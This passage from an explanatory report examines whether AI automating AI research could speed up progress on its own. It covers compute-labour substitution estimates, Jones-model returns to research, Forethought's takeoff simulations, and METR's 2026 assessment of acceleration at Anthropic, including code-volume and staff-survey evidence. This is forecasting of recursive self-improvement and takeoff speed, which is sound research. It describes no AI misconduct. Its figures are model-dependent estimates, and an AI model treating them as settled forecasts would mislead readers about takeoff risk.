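In the first version of the analysis, K is raw compute and the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, a lab would use six times as much compute per employee if compute became half as expensive relative to wages. In the second version, K is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero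 would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two versions disagree because they measure different prices. Over the decade, the labs shifted their spending towards compute. The price of a FLOP fell dramatically relative to wages in that time, so by this measure the shift came as compute got cheaper, which implies that the labs were using it in place of labour. But the leading models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, the labs spent a larger share on compute even as its price rose, which usually means that buyers can't do without it.

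Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with parts of the data and with a different way of calculating compute prices.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but the last row is an exception. Its σ of 0.89 is slightly below 1, so even with raw compute, the pace of progress would have a ceiling, at about 330 times today's pace if a is 0.5. The estimate is close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance.

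The weakest part of the data is research compute, which labs rarely publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates of σ would not change. A changing ratio would distort them, especially in the second version, where the assumption gives every lab the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The ratio seems to change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

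Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first has better data. If it were right, though, adding the size of the labs' training runs to the equation should not have changed the result, but doing so reversed it. They conclude that the risk of a compute bottleneck depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. A year later, both co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and others, which calls the findings inconclusive.

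The study also treats all labour as alike, so it can't show what smarter or faster researchers would achieve. Newer work doesn't answer this either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations, but its model leaves out experiment compute and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. A shortage of experiment compute therefore can't slow progress in the simulations.

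### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be to give a lab's teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute and measure each team's progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives. A lab could vary AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

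Doubling labour is too small a change to reveal much about the ceiling. With a at 0.5 and compute fixed, it raises the pace by 38% if ρ is −0.4, by 40% if ρ is −0.2 and by 41% if ρ is 0. These differences are too small for any manager to notice, and a trial would need an enormous number of teams to detect them.

A lab can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it can give some teams a hundredth of their usual compute. By the formula, their progress would slow down 10-fold if ρ is 0, 17-fold if it is −0.2 and 26-fold if it is −0.4. The trial would have to run long enough for the teams to adapt, because people used to large experiments might achieve almost nothing in the first few weeks, which would make compute look like a tighter bottleneck than it is.

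Such trials are much easier when the researcher is an AI, because a lab can run the same one many times with different budgets. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment built for this. The AI gets a fixed budget and decides how much of it to spend on generating data, training models and evaluating them. Each step has a price, and when the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. By changing only the budget, the lab can see how the AI's results depend on its resources.

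Choosing better experiments is one of the main ways labour could replace compute, and *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI does this compared with human experts. The AI under test decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the experiments. The AI under test has 40 hours on a single H100 to reach the best score it can. If it needed only 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40, its better judgement would be worth as much as doubling the compute on that task.

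Forty hours on an H100 costs about $80 and provides at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Grok 4's training run used over three million times as much. An AI that is good at choosing experiments of the smaller size may be much worse at predicting what will work in a leading model, especially because some algorithms show their full advantage only at large scale. Researchers could test how well small-scale results carry over by taking many ideas that look promising in small runs and trying them in much larger ones. If small runs reliably identify the ideas that work best at large scale, a large AI workforce could make rapid progress on a fixed supply of chips. Only a handful of companies have enough compute to run this test at frontier scale.

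## Would AI that improves AI keep speeding up, or slow down again?

If AI did all of a lab's research, each gain in algorithmic efficiency would let the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips to look for the next one. The next gain would probably be harder to find, because the easy discoveries tend to come first. Progress would speed up if the workforce grew faster than the difficulty, and slow down if it didn't.

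Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need 4.5 months to write 18. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and any number of them would take less than eight months in total.

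### The Jones model

Most models of this feedback start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace only 1.5-fold, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

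Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises, so steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. Economists have found this pattern in fields from farming to semiconductors.

When AI does the research, L becomes the number of AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets this equal to the lab's computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, A. The growth rate is then δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). With C fixed, growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. It slows down if r is below 1.

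The same result follows from the definition of r. If r is 1.2, efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much work as the last (2^(1/1.2)). If there is no penalty for parallel work, twice as many researchers finish it in 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long as the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

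### What happens over ten doublings

Ten doublings raise efficiency 1,024-fold, enough to cover the 1,000-fold gap in effective compute that took 2.8 years to close in the earlier example. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant. Its last column adds a penalty because researchers duplicate work and share a fixed amount of experiment compute. The penalty uses the median assumption from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that doubling the AI workforce raises the pace of progress only 1.23-fold.

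| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last, no penalty | Ten doublings, no penalty | Ten doublings, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 1,500 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | 13 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months | 5.6 months |

When r is close to 1, its exact value matters less over this distance than one might expect. Even at 0.8, where progress slows throughout, the lab closes the gap in 25 months without the penalty because it started so fast. With the penalty, the difference between 0.8 and 1.2 is about four months. When r is below 1, the penalty shortens the time needed to close the gap because it weakens the whole feedback loop, including the slowdown.

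The value of r matters much more later on. Without the penalty, the next ten doublings would take two months at an r of 1.2 and almost 12 years at an r of 0.8. So the initial speed matters most if general intelligence is only a thousandfold gain away when AI takes over research, while r matters most if it is a millionfold gain away.

### Accelerating without reaching infinity

With r constant at 1.2 and no penalty, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about nine months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and shows that it partly reflects the choice of formula. If Ȧ were proportional to A × log A, for example, growth would still outpace any exponential, but efficiency would be finite at every date. Models that use only powers of A leave out this possibility.

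Ord also points to the *generation time*, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if this time shrinks towards zero. In the example with r at 1.2, the thirteenth doubling takes a quarter of a month. If training and testing prevent any doubling from taking less than that, progress stops accelerating and settles at four doublings a month. That is 48 doublings a year, so takeoff could still be extremely fast even though a minimum generation time prevents growth from reaching infinity.

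### How researchers estimate r

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought's first report cites a study in which the typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Researchers have made more careful estimates for particular fields.

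| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | not given |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | not given |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the data are weak. They usually count researchers or papers as if all were equally useful, and they leave out ideas borrowed from other fields. They also come from a period when computing power was growing fast. If extra chips produced some of the gains, attributing all of them to researchers makes the estimate too high for a lab whose chips stay fixed. For this reason, Forethought's first report lowered its best-guess range from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

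The later Forethought report began with computer vision, which it considered the best data, and made a series of adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI smarter, which helps more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
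| Returns worsen by 2030 as software improves | 1.2 |

Nearly every step is a judgement, and small changes move r across the threshold. Without the adjustment for smarter AI, and with the others kept in proportion, r would be about 0.6. The adjustment for experiment compute matters almost as much. Forethought cut r by a quarter to account for compute no longer growing. Its assumption that labour and compute each contribute half of algorithmic progress might suggest halving r instead, which would give a final value of about 0.8. Forethought chose the smaller cut partly because the number of near-frontier experiments hadn't grown much anyway, and partly because post-training depends less on big experiments.

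Forethought allows for this by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, or from a third of its median to three times its median. That gives about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates. This figure reflects Forethought's uncertainty, and better data could raise or lower it substantially.

### More researchers or better ones?

Another weakness of the Jones model is that it treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher. In the basic version, efficiency gains make AI researchers more numerous but no smarter, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound on what might happen. Forethought adjusts for smarter AI by converting better researchers into extra copies, but nobody knows how many copies a smarter researcher should count as.

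Tadepalli avoids part of the problem by dividing research into tasks. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and *capability* is the share of tasks it can do. Tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research, so a million copies of an AI that can't choose good experiments would eventually have to wait for people to choose them. But an AI that can do every task also achieves little if the lab can afford to run only a few copies. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 on both measures.

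Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45. The estimate is based on METR's time horizon and task lengths, which imply that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This is probably too optimistic for research, because METR's tasks are much tidier than real research projects.

The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. This estimate comes from efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. The two rates are so close that a modest error in either could change the conclusion. The simulations never produced an acceleration when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, but did 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an acceleration.

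### How much better can software get?

No algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, so the returns to research must eventually fall to zero. How soon they fall below 1 depends partly on how much room for improvement remains.

Forethought's estimate starts from the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a person's brain performs while they grow up and become an expert. If the first AI that could do all AI research took 10²⁸ FLOP to train, an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need 10,000 times less. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought puts this gap at 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold.

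It then estimates how much better than the brain a learning system could be. By the Chinchilla rule, the brain has far too little data for its number of connections, and correcting this might give a 10-fold to 100,000-fold improvement. Experts also spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to their work, and their teaching materials could be better. The brain has to fit inside a skull, and signals travel slowly between its parts. Multiplying guesses for these and other factors gives 4 to 14 powers of ten. Forethought lowered the top figure to 10 because some of the factors may overlap. Including the previous step, the total is 6 to 16 powers of ten.

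This is the most speculative part of the model. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is less than three powers of ten, and no comparable measurement has shown a gain close to ten powers of ten. The starting point may also be out of date. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so if AI that can do all the research needs about that much, the gap to human learning would be two powers of ten smaller than Forethought's central figure.

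In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 and progress begins to slow a sixth of the way to the limit, which is just under two of the eleven powers of ten of possible improvement in the median case. If r starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for almost three-quarters of the way.

Parts of the training process may reach their limits much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which can improve only twofold if it already uses 50% of their capacity. If AI made half of the training process 100 times cheaper but could not improve the other half, the total cost would fall by just under half. They expect such effects to cause "growth spurts", in which AI improves whatever it is good at improving and then stalls until it learns to improve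 the rest.

### Three, ten or thirty times faster

Forethought's simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a lab with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. This gives the lab 900 times as much research labour. Because compute stays fixed, Forethought assumes that software (algorithms, data and post-training) would improve only 2 to 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

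The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, and their average implies that software would improve about 10 times as fast. Others said that with a tenth of their compute they would work about 40% more slowly, and one forecast's speed-up of 21 is derived from their answers. A formula like those in the previous section gives 15, the product of 2.8 for more researchers and 5.5 for faster ones. Forethought chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

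It concludes that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as in recent years and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. These multiples refer to progress from software and compute together. Forethought assumes that each contributed half of recent progress, so if compute is fixed, software has to improve six times as fast to deliver three years of progress in one.

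This lets readers check how much of the result comes from AI improving AI. The last column of the table is a separate calculation that uses Forethought's range for the initial speed-up and assumes progress continues at its initial pace.

| Progress at recent rates | Time taken | Chance in the simulation | Chance at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
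| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same with and without the feedback loop, because some simulations speed up, others slow down, and the two roughly cancel out over a year. The best-known findings therefore mostly reflect the assumed initial speed-up, which is based on a few surveys and a formula. Acceleration has a much larger effect on short bursts of progress, doubling the chance of three years' progress in four months.

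The conclusion about fitting 30 years of progress into one year also follows from an assumption. The simulations assume that software limits allow at most 16 years of progress at recent rates, so none of them could produce 30. Forethought acknowledges this and says that such a jump would take a further improvement of about 30 powers of ten or a new kind of AI.

In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. That version starts earlier, with a median r of 1.7 and more room for improvement. In another variant, labs use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, which barely changes the results. All the versions hold compute fixed after full automation, so they leave out any progress from new chips.

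### Is the loop strong enough now?

Forethought's model describes AI that doesn't exist yet. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the loop could already sustain itself, using capability scores on the ECI. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency growth > 1

They set the return to research, r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimated the last quantity at 6.5 by comparing models' scores with their training compute. At that value, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points and tripling it adds about 7. Each point therefore has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

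Suppose a lab triples its algorithmic efficiency and its next model scores 7 points higher. If each point adds 15% to research effort, compounded continuously, total effort roughly triples. When r is 1, that is just enough to offset how much harder the next threefold gain is to find, and progress speeds up if each point adds more than 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

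The authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also applies only to people's own work, while research effort includes the compute used for experiments. If labour accounts for 40% of research effort, a rough estimate based on Anthropic's 2025 budget, then making labour four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.7-fold, or 3.5% per point.

But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the sixteen points, the recent figure would be 17% per point, above the threshold. The authors say that the gain per point has been rising.

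### Testing the 15% threshold

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use the 2024 estimate of 3-fold a year, but other estimates are 6-fold or 10-fold. Faster progress from the same research effort implies a higher r, so AI has to add less effort to keep the loop going. The following thresholds come from putting other growth rates into the paper's formula, a calculation the paper does not make.

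| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Threshold if research effort grew 3-fold a year | Threshold if research effort grew 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 23% |
| 6-fold | 9% | 14% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 11% |

With 6-fold progress and unchanged research effort, the threshold is 9.4% and the current estimate is 8.7% before rounding. With 10-fold progress, the estimate is above the threshold, so under the model a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed in the calibration, especially since labs began running large numbers of coding agents. If effort grew 5-fold a year, the threshold is above 9% in every row.

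Actual ECI scores provide a rough check. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the best scores rose by nearly 18 points a year. The slope of 6.5 predicts almost exactly that rate if algorithms improve 3-fold a year and training compute grows 5-fold. But 10-fold algorithmic progress would add 15 points a year by itself, so training compute could have grown only slightly. The lower threshold is therefore plausible only if recent models improved without much larger training runs, as Anthropic says its own have.

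The slope is uncertain too. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so a comparison across years can overstate how much of the gain came from compute. If the true slope were 4, the threshold would be 25% with 3-fold progress and 12% with 10-fold progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain per point without staff surveys. Older data suggest that one more ECI point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The increase in total research effort is that percentage times the share of the research budget spent on running them. If the share is 10%, each point adds only 1.5% to 3%. Even at 30%, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of the budget to reach the 15% threshold, or a quarter to reach 7%.

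Labs don't publish this share, but the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding models suggests it could change a lot within a year. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say its most uncertain part is the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress.

A lab could measure that effect by giving some research teams a new model while others keep the old one. If the new model were ten points better, total research effort would have to rise 4.7-fold to meet the 15% threshold and about 2.1-fold to meet the 7% threshold. Even a fairly small trial should be enough to detect differences that large.

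## Is progress already speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Until a lab runs such a trial, the evidence has to come from trends in capability, counts of code, staff surveys and an outside inspection of Anthropic. Progress seems to have sped up twice. The first speed-up came in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and AI probably did little to cause it. The second began in late 2025, at least at Anthropic, and AI is probably now its main cause.

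### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon so that steady doubling would appear as a straight line. It then fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of scores.

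On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models generally gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. These measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and labs have not recently trained models for such conditions. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

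METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizons doubled about every seven months. On the updated set of tasks it introduced in 2026, the horizons of recent models were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the old rate and 100 hours at the new one.

The speedup that began in 2024 could have happened without AI helping with research. Coding agents had no clear benefit before 2025, so they are unlikely to be the cause. A more likely cause is reinforcement learning, which labs could scale up very fast because they had used so little of it. Suppose a lab's total training compute grows 5-fold a year, and in the first year the share going to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 250-fold that year. It can grow at most 10-fold the next year, even if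 its share rises to 100%, and only 5-fold a year after that. If this explains the faster trend, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of training compute.

Epoch AI's data can't show whether progress will keep speeding up. On individual measures, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the scores about as well as the two straight lines did. Labs also began using more compute for each answer at about the same time as they expanded reinforcement learning, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

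### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the second speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

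Press reports give different numbers for this because several estimates exist.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth in the AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95%) |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | not given |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times | not given |

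The 95% interval covers only the growth of benchmark scores. Its lower end is 1.5, so chance variation in the scores is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. The range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement of how much faster Anthropic's capabilities are actually improving. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team did not fully agree, but most of those on the project came to accept the doubling.

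METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies them as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. These newer models help distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. Suppose the index had been rising 15 points a year, and one exceptional model added 13 extra points. The index would rise 28 points that year, almost twice the usual amount. If the old rate then returned, it would rise 43 points over two years instead of 30, only 1.4 times as much.

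Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, could have been such a jump. Todd argued that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, but it made a big gain on a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The index may therefore miss some of the progress that matters most for research.

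### What METR thinks caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still have contributed a lot to progress, but if it grew no faster after October 2025 than before, something else must have sped progress up.

Another explanation is harder for outsiders to rule out. A lab can get another one-time gain by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, even if its total compute stays the same. METR had separate compute figures for different parts of training, so it could have looked for this shift. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't check whether it happened.

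METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is a share of the speed-up's logarithm, AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast and everything else made it 1.1 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of 1.9 times. AI's share was smaller at first, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

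After seeing the internal data, METR found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. Before that, it had reason to be sceptical of a large acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast. METR is not confident in its conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

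Progress could double in speed without the acceleration sustaining itself. If AI's help stayed at its present level, Anthropic might keep improving its models at about the new pace, but no faster. For the pace to keep rising, each new model would have to increase research effort by about 15% per ECI point gained, according to one estimate.

### Why the estimate could be wrong

The doubling could be an overestimate if METR gave too little weight to improvements unrelated to AI. The AECI also concentrates on verifiable tasks, on which models improve most easily. And there are reasons to think Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than METR measured, the increase on the AECI would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.5.

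METR could also have underestimated the change. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and AI may take over more research tasks and speed up progress further. Benchmark scores have sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

The process also had weaknesses. METR says its supply of information was relatively narrow. It worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, who collected much of the data and did some of the analysis, and Anthropic turned down a small number of requests. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement.

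Anthropic's assessment has moved in the same direction. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold for dramatic acceleration in the company's safety policy. Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was well short of such a doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, read the November report as showing that the company had crossed the threshold.

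According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Because the announcement is partly a forecast, it adds less to METR's finding than it might seem to.

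METR's report covers only Anthropic, but progress may be speeding up at OpenAI too. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, though its figures don't show how much of the speedup came from AI.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the increase implies for research, but some colleagues dispute the note's conclusions.

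Kwa's simplest formula is

U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which the amount of code increases, β (beta) is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the factor by which their total output increases. If researchers spent half their time coding, producing eight times as much code multiplies their total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work.

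The answer depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. If code is of little use without the other work, researchers would spend less of their time coding, perhaps only 17%, and would have to write code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. The time this frees for other work would raise their output 2.75-fold. If code can replace most of the other work, researchers would spend 95% of their time coding and would have to write code only 4.2 times as fast to produce the same amount. Their output would then rise 3.07-fold.

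If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. He settles on about 2.5.

A line of code may be less useful than it used to be, which would weaken this evidence. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task as they did without it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the true increase is about 4.4-fold and researchers' output has only roughly doubled. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a web page for watching an experiment run, and some may do so simply because they enjoy it.

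When researchers work faster, the company's progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because they still share a limited supply of compute. Kwa uses a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55. The same two formulas can be applied to Anthropic's earlier code figures.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Researchers' output | Pace of progress |
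|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

These figures fit METR's view that AI explained only part of the speed-up in late 2025 and most of it by October 2026. But this is only mild support, because the time spent coding and the exponent are both guesses. Correcting for longer code lowers the pace in spring 2026 from 1.8 times to about 1.5 times.

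### Four times, then twelve times as productive

Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In March 2026, the typical Anthropic employee reported that AI had raised their output fourfold. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

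METR (2026) raised similar doubts in May when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence, citing the small sample, the survey's wording and how hard it is for people to judge their own productivity.

METR (2025) had seen this difficulty in its early-2025 trial, which randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI for each task on software they knew well. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but developers may still misjudge their own speed. By 2026, METR could not easily repeat the trial because too many developers were unwilling to work without AI.

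The developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Even if Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by as much, a reported 12-fold gain would still be an 8-fold one. A larger problem is that experts disagree widely about how individual productivity translates into the company's progress. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, and puts the figure in the AI Futures timelines model at around eight. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it observed.

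The next table assumes that progress grows with some fixed power of productivity and chooses the power to match each estimate.

| Source of the estimate | Productivity gain needed to double progress | Progress at 4 times the productivity | Progress at 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 times | 2.1 times | 3.9 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| AI Futures model | 8 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
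| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

A true 12-fold gain could therefore mean anything from a modest speed-up in progress to a near-quadrupling. The surveys are compatible with METR's doubling, but also with many other results.

Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads, 26%, is easier to interpret. If Claude did that work without any human time, and people were no faster at the other 74%, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much work. That isn't enough to double the pace of progress, even before allowing for limited compute. Most of AI's contribution must come from helping people with work they still lead, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR.

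### Discoveries outside the labs

If AI is making research much faster, some of the effect should show up in public. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026) checks for this by comparing the rate of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms before and after January 2026.

Security changed the most. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of those 39. Disclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox rose from 210 to 342 over the same periods. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly, perhaps because many of the new finds are minor or because attacks come later.

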